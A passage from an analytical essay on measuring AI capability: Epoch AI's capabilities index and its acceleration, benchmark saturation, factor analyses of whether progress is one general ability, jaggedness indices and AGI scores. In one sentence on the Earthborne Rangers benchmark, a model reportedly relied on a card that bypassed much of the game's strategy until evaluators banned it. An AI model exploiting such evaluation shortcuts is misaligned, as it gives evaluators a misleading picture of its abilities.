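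In the original paper, Ho and colleagues fixed the scale differently, by giving WinoGrande, an old test of common-sense reasoning, a difficulty of 0 and a slope of 1. GPT-4 then scored 1.60, Claude 3.5 Sonnet 1.81 and GPT-5 2.65, so one unit on their scale equals about 24 ECI points. Because the zero is arbitrary in both versions, GPT-5's 15% higher ECI score does not mean it is 15% more capable than Claude 3.5 Sonnet, just as 30°C is not 15% hotter than 26°C.

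### The trend since GPT-4

The table below lists some of the models that set a record on release. The figures up to June 2026 come from Epoch AI's data of September 1, 2026, and those for GPT-6 Astra and Claude Fable 5.2 come from its newsletter, *The Epoch Brief*, of November 11.

| Model | Released | ECI | 90% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | March 2023 | 126.2 | 120.8–130.1 |
| Claude 3 Opus | February 2024 | 126.5 | 122.1–128.9 |
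| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | June 2024 | 130 | fixed |
| o1 | December 2024 | 142.7 | 140.9–143.7 |
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | 150 | fixed |
| Gemini 3 Pro | November 2025 | 153.1 | 151.3–155.1 |
| GPT-5.5 Pro | April 2026 | 161.7 | 159.0–164.9 |
| Claude Fable 5 | June 2026 | 162.5 | 159.3–165.8 |
| GPT-6 Astra | September 2026 | 169 | – |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | November 2026 | 174 | – |

GPT-4 had the highest score for almost a year, until Claude 3 Opus beat it by 0.3 points, far less than the uncertainty in either score. The first record-holder whose whole uncertainty interval lies above GPT-4's is o1-mini, a small reasoning model that OpenAI released in September 2024, a year and a half after GPT-4.

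Epoch AI fitted one straight line to the record-setting reasoning models and another to the non-reasoning ones, from GPT-4 to GPT-4.5. The reasoning line rises by 14 points a year and the other by 6. Extended to November 12, 2026, the reasoning line reaches 168, with a 90% prediction interval from 164.5 to 174.1. Fable 5.2 came out three days earlier and scored 174, at the top of that range. On November 17, Epoch AI reported in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* that GPT-6.2 Astra roughly tied it. Two such scores from rival developers in the same month are somewhat better evidence of a further speed-up than one, which would be weak evidence, though the two models share most of the same benchmarks. Epoch AI has also changed how it estimates the scores, so the comparison with the earlier line is rough.

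The evidence for the earlier speed-up, in 2024, is stronger but also has weaknesses. In an analysis of data up to December 2025, Epoch AI fitted two connected straight lines to the record scores and estimated from the data where they met. In the best fit, the lines meet in April 2024, when the rate rises from about 8 points a year to about 15. The 90% intervals are wide, running from 1.3 to 3.1 for the ratio of the two rates and from March 2023 to August 2024 for the date.

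All of that interval comes before the first reasoning models, which counts against the idea that they caused the change. But the method may explain the early date. Two lines that have to meet can't show a sudden jump, so the fit has to start bending before the jump happens. Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) did find a jump. It fitted eight kinds of curve to part of the data and checked how well each predicted the rest. On the ECI, the best fits included separate lines for reasoning and non-reasoning models, with a one-off jump between them and then improvement two to three times as fast. A mathematics index and METR's time horizons, which measure the length of task a model can complete, gave much the same result.

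This kind of analysis can easily detect an acceleration that isn't there. In the original paper, Ho and colleagues ran their detector on synthetic data with no acceleration, and it detected one 38% of the time on average. In the real data, they found a 1.95-fold acceleration, just short of their twofold threshold. The later work is more convincing because it compares many curves on data they were not fitted to, and because three measures agree. However, all three depend heavily on programming and mathematics, where a computer can check the answers and reinforcement learning works best. The fourth measure, WeirdML, showed no acceleration.

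### What saturation does to precision

How tightly a score fixes a model's ability depends on where it falls on the S-curve. In the middle, a small difference in ability makes a visible difference to the score. Near the top, large differences in ability all produce scores in the high nineties. The steepness of the curve at score $s$ is $\alpha_b\, s(1-s)$, so if the score is off by $\varepsilon$, the estimate of ability is off by roughly

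$$\Delta C \approx \frac{\varepsilon}{\alpha_b\, s(1-s)}$$

ARC-AGI has a slope of 0.21. If its scores are typically off by four percentage points, a score of 50% determines a model's ability to within about 0.8 points, or three weeks of progress at 14 points a year. A score of 95% is about five times less precise, determining ability only to within 4 points, or more than three months of progress.

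That calculation assumes the same error everywhere on the curve. The ECI's current method assumes that errors shrink near 0% and 100%, in proportion to $\sqrt{s(1-s)}$. Under that assumption, the error at 95% is 1.7 points, a little over twice the error at 50%. The better assumption depends on where the errors come from. Random variation in which questions a model gets right shrinks near the ceiling, but error from wrong answer keys doesn't, because even a model that solves every maths problem correctly will lose marks on those questions.

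Frontier models now score near the maximum even on very hard tests. In late 2025, Ho and colleagues estimated that the hardest benchmarks were still well beyond the best models, and cited FrontierMath's Tier 4 as a very difficult one. Less than a year later, OpenAI reported that GPT-6 Astra scored 98% on Tier 4. WeirdML and ARC-AGI also do little to distinguish models at this level. By their curves, a model at 174 should score 91% on WeirdML and one at 180 should score 94%, while both should score over 99% on ARC-AGI.

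Epoch AI partly guards against this by including a model only if at least four of its scores lie between 10% and 90%. The intervals have still grown, from 3.6 points for GPT-5 Pro in October 2025 to 6.4 for Claude Fable 5. Saturation doesn't explain all of that growth, because GPT-5's score is fixed and uncertainty increases with distance from it.

New benchmarks have the opposite problem. When hardly any model does well on a test, nearly all the scores are on the flat bottom part of the curve, and Ho and colleagues think their method overestimates the test's difficulty. As better models take these tests, the difficulty estimates change, and so do other models' scores. In Epoch AI's data from around the end of 2025, Gemini 3 Pro was two points ahead of GPT-5.2. By September 2026, GPT-5.2 was ahead by a quarter of a point. Differences of a point or two between rivals are therefore not worth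 much attention.

### What the index can show about breadth

The ECI can be used to predict breadth, though it doesn't measure it. Epoch AI publishes a chart that converts an index value into an expected score on each benchmark. If the pass mark is 70%, a model should pass ARC-AGI once its index reaches about 149 and WeirdML once it reaches 156. A model at GPT-5's level should therefore pass ARC-AGI but fail WeirdML. Repeating this for all 41 benchmarks would give an expected breadth for any index value.

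Every curve in the formula rises, so a model with a higher index is predicted to do better on every test. This means expected breadth can never fall as the index rises, and two models with the same index should have the same strengths. Real models deviate from these predictions in ways that matter for breadth. Ho and colleagues found that Claude models did better than predicted on SWE-bench Verified, a test of real software repairs, and several did worse than predicted on GeoBench, in which the model guesses where a photograph was taken. Google's Gemini models tended to do the reverse. The predictions are good on average, but the index leaves out these deviations, which are needed to see what a new generation has gained or lost. A lost skill could also go unnoticed because most models have no score on most of the tests.

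The choice of benchmarks matters too. Epoch AI looks for tests that are diverse, economically valuable, unsaturated and widely used. Those criteria are sensible for comparing frontier models, but they don't produce a sample of what people do. Ho and colleagues acknowledge a probable bias towards mathematics and reasoning. Their 38 benchmarks include a creative-writing test, a video test and a factory-building game, but none involves keeping up a conversation with the same person for weeks, as an imitation of somebody would have to. The general index also has almost no cybersecurity tests, and Epoch AI had to add 34 to produce a separate cybersecurity score, according to its *Domain-specific ECI*.

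The index's weights raise the same problem as splitting "writing code" into four languages did in the previous section. If someone split a benchmark into two halves of similar difficulty, the fit would in effect count it twice. Harder tests also carry more information about frontier models, so a gain on a hard mathematics test can raise a model's index. A new everyday skill has no effect on the index if no benchmark measures it. Epoch AI's *FAQ* warns that a highly specialised model may get a low index despite being very capable in its field.

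Separate scores for mathematics and software engineering show some of this. A model that scores 160 in mathematics and 155 overall does as well on mathematics tests as one would expect of a model with an overall score of 160, and less well on other tests. But these scores can't show whether mathematics has improved faster than everything else over the years, because the method scales each to rise at the same overall pace as the general index.

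### The objection to the vertical axis

Epoch AI's *FAQ* compares the index to an IQ test and describes its scale as linear, so a rise from 100 to 110 should in theory be as impressive as one from 140 to 150. Gregory Lewis (2026) disputes this in *General capability—and capabilities generally—have no good y-axis*. Lewis accepts that the index can put models in roughly the right order but objects to treating the distances between them as real quantities, an assumption that any claim about the speed of progress depends on.

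The distances in ability come from the logistic curve rather than from the scores themselves. On that curve, going from 88% to 98% takes almost five times as much extra ability as going from 50% to 60%, whereas on a straight line the two steps would be equal. Ho and colleagues found that a straight line, cut off at 0% and 100%, fitted their data just as well, explaining 86.8% of the variation compared with 86.4% for the logistic curve. Lewis regards this as a fairly minor problem, because changing the curve for all benchmarks at once would alter the details but not the general picture.

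Lewis sees a more serious problem in the assumption that all benchmarks have the same shape of curve and differ only in its position and steepness. There is no obvious reason why this should hold across chess puzzles, science questions and coding tasks. People also write benchmarks to suit the models available at the time. If newer tests relate to ability in a systematically different way from older ones, the fit could make steady progress look like acceleration, or hide a real acceleration.

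Lewis thinks this may have happened in 2024. Reasoning models arrived at about the same time as a wave of new benchmarks in mathematics, coding and multistep reasoning, the areas where these models are strongest. As the scale relies more on such tests, reasoning models will pull ahead on it even if their other abilities have grown no faster than before. Using Epoch AI's public code, Lewis found that benchmarks released from 2024 onwards had slopes about 1.5 times as steep, on average, as earlier ones. This fits the theory, but Lewis notes that the slopes could also be steeper because the newer tests are better at separating models, in which case the method had accounted for the difference correctly.

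Two checks by Ho and colleagues support the index. When they repeatedly dropped some benchmarks at random, the rate of progress stayed between 0.43 and 0.64 of their units a year in 95% of the trials, compared with 0.55 on the full set, so the broad trend doesn't depend on a few benchmarks. They also found no clear evidence that developers had inflated their models' estimated abilities by training for particular tests. Among benchmarks from 2024 and later, those estimates were 0.12 units higher on tests that the big developers report than on tests they don't, which is less than three months of progress and could easily be chance. But neither check fully answers Lewis's objection, because dropping benchmarks at random leaves the mix of old and new tests much the same, and the second check compares new tests only with each other.

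Each ECI value corresponds to a set of expected scores, so the index has a concrete meaning whatever "capability" turns out to be, and it is a useful summary of benchmark results. But this doesn't make the points equal, because the improvement that ten points represents depends on the benchmark. A ten-point rise multiplies the odds of success by about 2.2 on WeirdML and by about 8 on ARC-AGI.

The acceleration would be entirely an illusion only if a point on the reasoning models' part of the scale represented about 43% as much real progress as a point on the earlier part (6 divided by 14), which would be a large distortion. WeirdML, a single test with one scale throughout, shows no acceleration. Lewis takes this as a hint that the acceleration on the ECI comes from the changing mixture of tests. Epoch AI suggests instead that developers have not been training for WeirdML's unusual conditions,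 which allow five attempts and no outside tools. Both explanations are plausible. WeirdML also has only about a year of data from before the reasoning models, so a real change might not show up in the results.

The same doubt affects comparisons between whole generations. When Ho and colleagues extended their analysis back to GPT-3, they found that the step from GPT-4 to GPT-5 was possibly twice as large as the step from GPT-3 to GPT-4. Many people had the opposite impression. Ho and colleagues suggest that the releases between GPT-4 and GPT-5, such as OpenAI's o3, made the change less noticeable, or that the early estimates are unreliable because few scores survive from that time. Lewis's explanation is that the method doesn't guarantee that its distances will match anyone's idea of progress. All of these explanations could be partly right. The order of the three models is not in doubt,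 but the index can't currently show which step was larger.

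## Testing whether progress is one ability or several

Ho and colleagues don't think the ECI's single number can fully describe what a model can do, but it predicts most benchmark scores well. This could be because a single ability underlies all the scores, or because developers have been improving many separate abilities at the same time.

The answer affects how far breadth should grow. If progress comes from a single ability, a model that gets better at mathematics and coding should also get better at tasks no developer had in mind, whereas a model with many separate abilities should improve only where someone worked to improve it.

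### Benchmarks that rise together

A rank correlation measures how similarly two tests order the same models, from 1 (the same order) through 0 (no relation) to −1 (the reverse order). Epoch AI calculated it for every pair of tests in a set of 15 benchmarks. The median was 0.79 for pairs in the same category, such as two mathematics tests, and 0.68 for pairs in different categories, such as a mathematics test and a coding test. So a model's rank on one benchmark is nearly as good a guide to its rank on a benchmark in a different category as to its rank on another in the same category.

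These figures may overstate how closely benchmarks agree on models of the same age. For example, METR's time horizons cover models from GPT-2 XL (2019) to Claude Opus 4.5 (2025), and almost any test would rank Claude Opus 4.5 higher. A pair of benchmarks also needed only five models in common to be included.

Amin (2026), in *The Growing Pains of Frontier Models*, looked at a shorter period, from June 2024 to March 2026. The comparison covers 34 models from ten developers on SWE-bench Verified, the test of software repairs, and GPQA Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions. The correlation was 0.72, which means that scores on one test account for about half of the variation on the other ($0.72^2 \approx 0.52$). The best-fitting line was

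$$\text{GPQA} = 0.513 \times \text{SWE-bench} + 46.4$$

A model that repairs 80% of the software faults should therefore score about 87% in science. The 95% prediction interval runs from 71% to 104%, which is above the maximum possible score. Five models released after the cut-off all fell inside their intervals, but intervals this wide are easy to fall inside.

Among models from the same developer, the correlation was above 0.87 for developers with four or more models. Amin attributes the lower overall correlation to differences in what developers emphasize. Google's models did better in science than the common line predicts, and Anthropic's did better in coding. The overall correlation is more dependable than these differences.

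Most of the scores come from the models' developers, and a few entries for older DeepSeek models look like results from a different test. Scores also depend on the test setup. Switching GPT-5.4 from its standard computing budget to its highest moved it 7.8 points towards science relative to the line.

### Principal component analysis

A matrix for 15 benchmarks has 105 different correlations, too many to take in at once. Principal component analysis (PCA) condenses them. Here are five invented models with scores on two tests:

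| Model | Released | Mathematics | Coding |
|---|---|---|---|
| V | 2023 | 30% | 40% |
| W | 2023 | 40% | 30% |
| X | 2024 | 50% | 50% |
| Y | 2025 | 60% | 70% |
| Z | 2025 | 70% | 60% |

The correlation between the tests is 0.8. PCA first puts the tests on a common scale, then finds the weighted sum of scores that captures the most variation between models. With two positively correlated tests, this first component is the sum of the two scores. On this component, V and W tie at the bottom, and Y and Z tie at the top. The second component is the difference between the scores, which separates the models better at coding (V and Y) from those better at math (W and Z).

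Each component has an eigenvalue, $\lambda$, which is the amount of variance it accounts for. With $K$ tests the eigenvalues add up to $K$. With two tests they are $1+r$ and $1-r$, where $r$ is the correlation, so here they are 1.8 and 0.2. Krakauer (2026), in *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI*, summarises eigenvalues with the first component's share of the variance and the effective number of dimensions:

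$$\rho_1 = \frac{\lambda_1}{\sum_k \lambda_k} \qquad\qquad d_{\text{eff}} = \frac{\left(\sum_k \lambda_k\right)^2}{\sum_k \lambda_k^2}$$

In the example, $\rho_1 = 1.8/2 = 90\%$ and $d_{\text{eff}} = 4/3.28 \approx 1.2$. If the two tests were perfectly correlated, $d_{\text{eff}}$ would be 1, and if they were uncorrelated, it would be 2.

In a small sample, the first component can account for a large share of the variation by luck, even if the tests are unrelated. Researchers therefore use parallel analysis. They scramble the scores or generate random ones, repeat this many times, and keep a component only if it is larger than its counterpart in 95% of the random data sets. Many studies use factor analysis, which is closely related to PCA but covers only the variation that the tests share.

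### From three factors to one

Burnell, Hao and colleagues (2023), in *Revealing the structure of language model capabilities*, analysed the scores of 29 models, mostly from the GPT-3 era, on 27 tasks from HELM. They found three factors, which they interpreted as comprehension (33% of the variance), language modelling, or predicting the next piece of text (31%), and reasoning (17%). Models trained to follow instructions tended to be better at reasoning but worse at language modelling, which a single ability would not easily explain. But 29 models are very few for 27 tasks, and the three-factor model fitted the data poorly.

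*Evidence of interrelated cognitive-like capabilities in large language models* (Ilić and Gignac, 2023) analyzed many more models, using the scores of 591 models on 12 tests. The average correlation between tests was 0.73, compared with 0.45 to 0.50 between mental tests in people. A general factor accounted for 66% of the variance, compared with 40% to 50% in people.

The choice of tests probably explains part of that gap. Nine of the 12 came from MMLU, and none required spatial reasoning. Long tests also give less noisy scores, and a model can answer thousands of questions, which would tire a person. On the six shortest tests the average correlation was 0.63, lower but still above the human figure.

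In Epoch AI's *Benchmark Scores = General Capability + Claudiness*, Greg Burnham applied PCA to the data behind the ECI. The first component explained about half of the variance and had positive weights on all the benchmarks. The second was only borderline significant. Models scored high on it if they were good at operating computers and carrying out office tasks but weak at vision and advanced mathematics. Burnham called it "Claudiness" because the top five models were all Claude models, while the bottom five were all OpenAI's. He had to estimate many missing scores from those of similar models, so the exact shares of variance are uncertain.

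Later studies mostly find one large factor, but the number of smaller ones varies. *A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation of LLM Cognitive Abilities* (2026) reports a single factor across ten standard benchmarks. *Cost-Efficient Estimation of General Abilities Across Benchmarks* (2026) also reports a dominant factor, though parallel analysis allowed up to three. *CogBattery* (2026), which gave language models tasks from human cognitive psychology instead of the usual AI benchmarks, found a much weaker first component.

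| Study | Models | First component or factor | Number retained |
|---|---|---|---|
| Burnell and colleagues | 29 | 33% | 3 |
| Ilić and Gignac | 591 | 66% | 1 general, 1 smaller |
| *A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation of LLM Cognitive Abilities* | 156 | 75% | 1 |
| *Cost-Efficient Estimation of General Abilities Across Benchmarks* | – | almost 70% | up to 3 |
| *CogBattery* | 54 | 39% | 2 |

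The percentages aren't strictly comparable, because the studies used different methods.

*One Capability or Many?* (Zhu, 2026) analyzes 96 model configurations from a July 2026 leaderboard, all with scores on the same 12 benchmarks. The first principal component accounted for 79% of the variance, and parallel analysis retained only one factor. The paper then checks what retaining one factor means for prediction by hiding one benchmark at a time and predicting its scores from the other 11. On four benchmarks of professional and agentic work, a plain average of the other scores explained 77% of the variation, and three factors explained 81%.

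That gain is small, but its 95% interval excludes zero, and Zhu found similar gains on seven of the other eight benchmarks. The gain appeared only with linear prediction methods, which fitted best; with methods based on decision trees, the single average did better. Zhu's results suggest that one number captures most of the differences between models but misses a small, real part of them.

### Correcting for release date

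Newer models tend to be better at everything, which can produce a strong general factor without any link between the abilities. In the invented example, the average score on both tests rises by 15 points a year. With that trend removed, V is 5 points below average in mathematics and 5 above in coding, while W is the reverse. Y and Z show the same pattern. Removing the trend changes the correlation between the two scores from 0.8 to −1, because among models of the same age, the one with the higher mathematics score has a coding score that is lower by the same amount.

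Krakauer made this correction on real data by fitting a straight line for each benchmark $j$,

$$X_{ij} = \alpha_j + \beta_j t_i + \varepsilon_{ij}$$

where $X_{ij}$ is the score of model $i$ and $t_i$ is its release date. The remainder, $\varepsilon_{ij}$, is how much better or worse the model did than its date predicts. For 19 models on five benchmarks, the first component's share fell from 90% to 77% and the average correlation from 0.82 to 0.71. Every correlation stayed positive. Real models are therefore quite unlike the invented ones: those that are ahead of their time on one of these tests tend to be ahead on the others.

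The correction can also remove too much. If a single ability existed and improved steadily, much of its effect would look like a date trend, and the correction would remove it. Zhu makes this point about a similar analysis, in which the first factor's share fell from 74.5% to 59.6%. The 95% interval for that change runs from a rise of 5 points to a fall of 33, so even its direction is uncertain.

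Model size raises a similar problem. Kearns (2026), in *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations*, found one dominant factor across 19 BIG-Bench Hard tasks and argued that it mostly reflected model size. Controlling for size lowered the average correlation between tasks from 0.64 to 0.48. Kearns's preferred statistical model, which accounts for size and uses mathematically transformed scores, has two large factors (41% and 36% of the shared variance) instead of one with 72%. But a version fitted to the same transformed scores without size gave almost the same split (41% and 37%), so the transformation seems to have divided the factor more than accounting for size did.

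### Did the general factor decline?

Krakauer also grouped the models by period and ran a separate PCA on each group, using four benchmarks: MMLU, GSM8K, MATH and the coding test HumanEval.

| Period | Models | Average correlation | First component |
|---|---|---|---|
| February 2019 – February 2023 | 3 | 0.72 | 79% |
| March 2023 – March 2024 | 8 | 0.90 | 92% |
| April – September 2024 | 7 | 0.73 | 80% |
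| From September 2024 | 4 | 0.43 | 64% |

Krakauer thinks developers all began by training ever larger models on more data, then diverged as they added reasoning, tools and specialised training. This would explain the fall from 92% to 64%, but the 64% is based on only four models. When Krakauer scrambled the data for seven models, the first component still reached about 64% or more by chance one time in twenty. With four models, this would happen more often. The 64% is therefore compatible with either a weakened general factor or an unchanged one.

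When Krakauer added models one by one in order of release, without removing the old ones, the share stayed above 90%. It peaked at 95.5% in early 2024 and ended at 93.3%. This doesn't rule out a decline, because the large differences between old and new models dominate the pooled data.

A comparison of seven models in each period on five benchmarks is somewhat better evidence. The share fell from 92% in the period to March 2024 to 77% in the following six months, and the effective number of dimensions rose from 1.2 to 1.6. Specialisation may have caused this, but so could saturation. Average scores rose from 59% to 80%, and as models bunch near the ceiling, random error makes up more of the remaining differences. The earlier period was also about twice as long, which left more time for shared improvement to raise the correlations. No second component passed parallel analysis in any period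 large enough to test.

### Abilities that factor analysis cannot detect

The ADeLe Team, whose own method starts from a fixed list of abilities, objects to this whole approach. Factors describe differences between the models in a sample, so an ability that all of them have, or that none of them have, never appears as a factor. Factors also depend on the tests, and a collection made up mostly of mathematics and reasoning can't reveal a separate social ability. The team blames changing samples of models and narrow sets of tests for the disagreement over whether there are one, two or three factors.

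This is a serious limitation for studying breadth. If all five invented models gained 20 points in coding, the number passing coding at a 70% pass mark would rise from one to three, but the correlation would still be 0.8 and the first component would still account for 90% of the variance. A whole generation of models could therefore gain a new ability without any change in the factors.

Models could have only one to three abilities and still be very uneven, though the team also argues that these two beliefs are inconsistent. The number of factors describes how models differ from each other, not how evenly any one of them performs. If all models are good at algebra and bad at reading clocks, they are uneven in the same way, and a single factor could still account for most of the differences between them.

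### The deep and contingent readings

Burnham describes two possible worlds that would produce much the same benchmark scores. In the "deep" world, one underlying ability governs performance on tasks that look unrelated, so a developer who improves that ability improves performance on all of them. In the "contingent" world, the abilities are independent, and developers pay to improve each one because customers want models that can do many things.

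The history of language models supports the view that one underlying ability drives much of the progress. Training on ordinary web text, for no particular task, produced models that beat specialised systems at many language tasks. The correlations also hold across developers with different data and methods, and they remain after correcting for date. If the abilities were independent, we might expect more models that excel at science but are very bad at coding.

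The contingent reading can explain this if the common factor is money. The leading developers all sell to similar customers and watch the same benchmarks, so they all have reason to buy training data for mathematics, science and code. A developer with more money can buy more of each, and its models will then be ahead of others of the same age on all three. Burnham points to the heavy spending on specialised training environments for particular industries, which would be puzzling if improvement in one area carried over freely to the rest. Claudiness also fits this reading, because Anthropic concentrated on agentic coding and its models of that time did not become exceptional at advanced mathematics.

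Progress could also fall somewhere between one ability and several. Krakauer recalls Godfrey Thomson's 1916 theory of human intelligence, in which each test draws on many small abilities and tests correlate because they share some of them. Mathematics and coding might both use careful step-by-step reasoning, for example, while comforting a friend shares little with either. Improvement on one task would then spread more to tasks that use more of the same abilities.

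These readings lead to different forecasts for skills that developers aren't paying to improve. If imitating a particular private person is such a skill, it should improve with general capability under the deep reading and stay roughly where it is under the contingent one.

### Experiments that could separate them

Burnham proposes finding a benchmark that measures something unusual and absent from the training data, then checking whether scores on it follow general capability. They should in the deep world but not in the contingent world. Outsiders don't know what the models trained on, though, so they can't be sure what is unusual. Benchmarks on which the best models fail also attract more attention, which could make the link look weaker than it is.

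The test in Epoch AI's *Earthborne Rangers (EBR-bench)* comes close to this. Models play a fairly obscure card-based board game ten times, taking notes as they go, and try to complete up to 21 objectives. Their score is the better of their last two games. Early models scored well below an expert. Since the release of GPT-6 Astra, frontier models have scored above the median human on average and have occasionally matched the best players. Astra at first relied on one card that bypasses much of the game's strategy, so Epoch AI banned the card and published Astra's score from a run without it.

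This is evidence for the deep reading, since it seems unlikely that a developer tried to make skill at Earthborne Rangers a selling point. But the game requires planning, note-taking and long stretches of consistent work, which developers do train agents for, so it may be less unusual than it looks. Epoch AI's *9 big questions benchmarks can help answer* (2026) adds two similar results. Models have improved at puzzles from a game that Epoch AI has not disclosed, and they write large programs almost as well in rare programming languages as in common ones. It treats the reason for the correlations as an open question. It is also unclear how far the gains from reinforcement learning carry over to very different tasks, including those whose results are hard to check.

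A more direct approach is to train a model in one area and measure the others. The published experiments give mixed results:

- *How and Why LLMs Generalize* (2025) compares models trained only on mathematics. Reinforcement learning preserved their other skills better than fine-tuning on worked examples did, but gains outside mathematics were limited.
- *When Domains Interact* (2026) describes reinforcement learning on mathematics, science, logic or puzzles, one at a time, in a small model with about 4 billion parameters. Training in other areas interfered more with mathematics and science than with logic and puzzles.
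- *Paying Less Generalization Tax* (2026) reports that agents trained on Sokoban, a simple box-pushing game, did better in a simulated science environment than agents trained on more realistic household tasks. Surface similarity was not what mattered most.
- In *Every Coin Has Two Sides* (2026), a student model learned from a teacher model using only mathematics prompts, and also improved at code and science. The transfer was weaker when teacher and student had different origins.

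The last result is weaker evidence for the deep reading than it seems, because the student was copying a teacher that might already have been good at code and science. Across the experiments, training in one area often helps in another, but how much depends on the areas and the method. This is closer to Thomson's overlapping abilities than to one ability or to complete independence. Small models may also transfer less than frontier models do. The developers of frontier models know what is in their training data, so they could settle much of this by leaving one kind of task out of training entirely and reporting how much their models still improve at it.

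## Measuring how uneven a model's abilities are

Frontier models' abilities are very uneven, even if only a few factors explain the differences between models. A model may finish a hard proof and then misread the clock in a photograph. Researchers call this jaggedness, and even the newest models get the label. Mowshowitz reports that Ethan Mollick, a business professor who writes about AI, called Claude Fable 5.2 "jagged AGI".

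Measuring jaggedness starts with an ability profile, which is a list of one model's scores on different abilities. The scores have to be comparable, but raw percentages aren't, since 60% would be excellent in a mathematics olympiad and poor on a test of telling the time. Most attempts therefore compare models with people, so a jagged model is one whose pattern of strengths and weaknesses differs from people's.

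### The jaggedness index

Meredith Ringel Morris, who also led the work on levels of AGI, has proposed a single number for this with other researchers at Google DeepMind. Morris, Altman and colleagues (2026), in *Characterizing Model Jaggedness Supports Safety and Usability*, begin with the model's score $x_i$ on each task $i$. They subtract the human average $\mu_i$ and divide by the standard deviation of human scores, $\sigma_i$, which measures how widely people's results vary. This gives a z-score, the number of standard deviations by which the model is above or below the average person. They then cap it at a limit $C$, for example 3, so that one vastly superhuman skill can't swamp everything else:

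$$z_i = \max\left(-C,\ \min\left(C,\ \frac{x_i - \mu_i}{\sigma_i}\right)\right)$$

The jaggedness index is the standard deviation of these capped scores over all $N$ tasks, where $\bar{z}$ is their mean:

$$J = \sqrt{\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}(z_i - \bar{z})^2}$$

A model that is one standard deviation better than people at everything has an index of 0, as does one that is one standard deviation worse at everything. The index reaches its maximum, $C$, if half of the scores are at the upper limit and half are at the lower limit. Individual people are uneven too, so the baseline is a group, either a cross-section of adults or experts at the task.

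Morris and colleagues work through an example with two tasks: AIME 2025, the school mathematics exam, and ARC-AGI-1, the original set of grid puzzles.

| | AIME 2025 (out of 15) | ARC-AGI-1 |
|---|---|---|
| Human average | 6.24 | 64.2% |
| Human standard deviation | 3.5 | 22.8% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 13.20 (z = 1.99) | 41% (z = −1.02) |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 14.25 (z = 2.29) | 75% (z = 0.47) |

With only two tasks, the index is half the distance between the two z-scores. For Gemini 2.5 Pro that is $(1.99 + 1.02)/2 = 1.50$, and for Gemini 3 Pro it is $(2.29 - 0.47)/2 = 0.91$. Gemini's abilities on these two tasks became more even because it improved far more at the puzzles than at mathematics.

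Morris and colleagues offer this only as an illustration and leave the measurement of real models to later work. They are right to, because small changes to the example change the result. Suppose we replace the puzzles with ClockBench, a test of reading analogue clocks. On its leaderboard, Gemini 2.5 Pro scores 18.9%, Gemini 3 Pro 28.9% and people 90.7%. If the standard deviation of human scores is 20 points or less, both models are capped at −3, and the index rises from 2.49 for Gemini 2.5 Pro to 2.64 for Gemini 3 Pro, which makes the newer model more jagged. If we also remove the cap and set the standard deviation at exactly 20 points, the index again falls between the two models, from 2.79 to 2.69.

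The index also depends on which people set the baseline. The mathematics baseline comes from strong pupils who take the AIME, and the puzzle baseline from a more ordinary group. Most adults would solve few AIME problems or none. Measured against them, both Gemini models would probably reach the upper limit in mathematics, which would make their indices 2.01 and 1.26.

Both tests also have a ceiling. AIME has only 15 problems, so the mathematics z-score can't exceed 2.50, and the puzzle score can't exceed 1.57. A model with perfect results on both would still have an index of 0.47, even though neither test could detect a weakness in it.

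A useful version of the index would need dozens of tasks, chosen in advance, with results from the same group of people on all of them. It would also need a rule about tool use. Morris and colleagues compare models and people working without tools, but in practice both have calculators and search engines, which help most with the tasks they are worst at.

### An AGI score from ten abilities

Hendrycks, Song and colleagues (2025), in *A Definition of AGI*, used a much longer list of tasks. They defined AGI as matching the versatility and proficiency of a well-educated adult, and took their abilities from the Cattell-Horn-Carroll theory, which psychologists developed from a century of factor analyses of human tests. Each of ten broad abilities makes up a tenth of the total score, and a model with full marks would count as AGI. The table shows the score for each ability as a percentage of its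 maximum.

| Ability | GPT-4 (2023) | GPT-5 (2025) |
|---|---|---|
| General knowledge | 80% | 90% |
| Reading and writing | 60% | 100% |
| Mathematics | 40% | 100% |
| On-the-spot reasoning | 0% | 70% |
| Working memory | 20% | 40% |
| Long-term memory storage | 0% | 0% |
| Long-term memory retrieval | 40% | 40% |
| Visual processing | 0% | 40% |
| Auditory processing | 0% | 60% |
| Speed | 30% | 30% |
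| AGI score | 27% | 57% |

No ability got worse from GPT-4 to GPT-5. With a pass mark of 70%, breadth on this list rose from 0.1 to 0.4. GPT-4 passed only general knowledge, while GPT-5 also passed reading and writing, mathematics and reasoning.

Long-term memory storage means learning something new and keeping it. The tests include recalling the gist of a story after a delay, carrying out a procedure learned earlier, and applying someone's preferences consistently without a reminder. Neither model earned any points on this ability. Both earned 40% on retrieval, which covers how fluently and accurately a model uses what it already knows, including whether it makes things up.

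A full score represents the level of a well-educated adult, so the profile shows a model's weaknesses but not how far its strengths exceed that level. GPT-5 already scored 100% in mathematics, so GPT-6 Astra could not score higher, even though it scored 98% on the hardest tier of FrontierMath. Any model that keeps improving will therefore look more even on this scale, even if its mathematical ability is far ahead of its visual ability.

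Hendrycks and colleagues weighted the abilities equally to emphasise breadth, but it isn't obvious that speed should matter as much as reasoning. A newer score would help to show whether the memory gap has closed, but as of August 2026 their project website still listed only GPT-4 and GPT-5.

### What a stricter average assumes

An ordinary average lets a strength make up for a weakness. Fourati (2025), in *A Coherence-Based Measure of AGI*, objects that a system with no long-term memory shouldn't count as more than halfway to general intelligence because it is good at mathematics. The proposed remedy is the generalised mean, a family of averages with an adjustable exponent $p$. For $n$ scores $s_i$,

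$$M_p = \left(\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} s_i^{\,p}\right)^{1/p}$$

At $p = 1$, the generalized mean is the ordinary average. As $p$ approaches 0, it becomes the geometric mean, which is the $n$th root of the product of the $n$ scores. At $p = -1$, it is the harmonic mean, which low scores pull down even more. A model that scores 90% on one ability and 10% on another has an ordinary average of 50%, a geometric mean of 30% and a harmonic mean of 18%. A model that scores 50% on both gets 50% on all three measures.

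Fourati doesn't pick one exponent. The coherence measure is the average of $M_p$ over all values of $p$ from −1 to 1:

$$\text{Coherence} = \frac{1}{2}\int_{-1}^{1} M_p \, dp$$

| | $p=1$ | $p=0.5$ | $p=0$ | $p=-0.5$ | $p=-1$ | Coherence |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 27% | 16% | 0% | 0% | 0% | 7% |
| GPT-5 | 58% | 50% | 16% | 0% | 0% | 24% |

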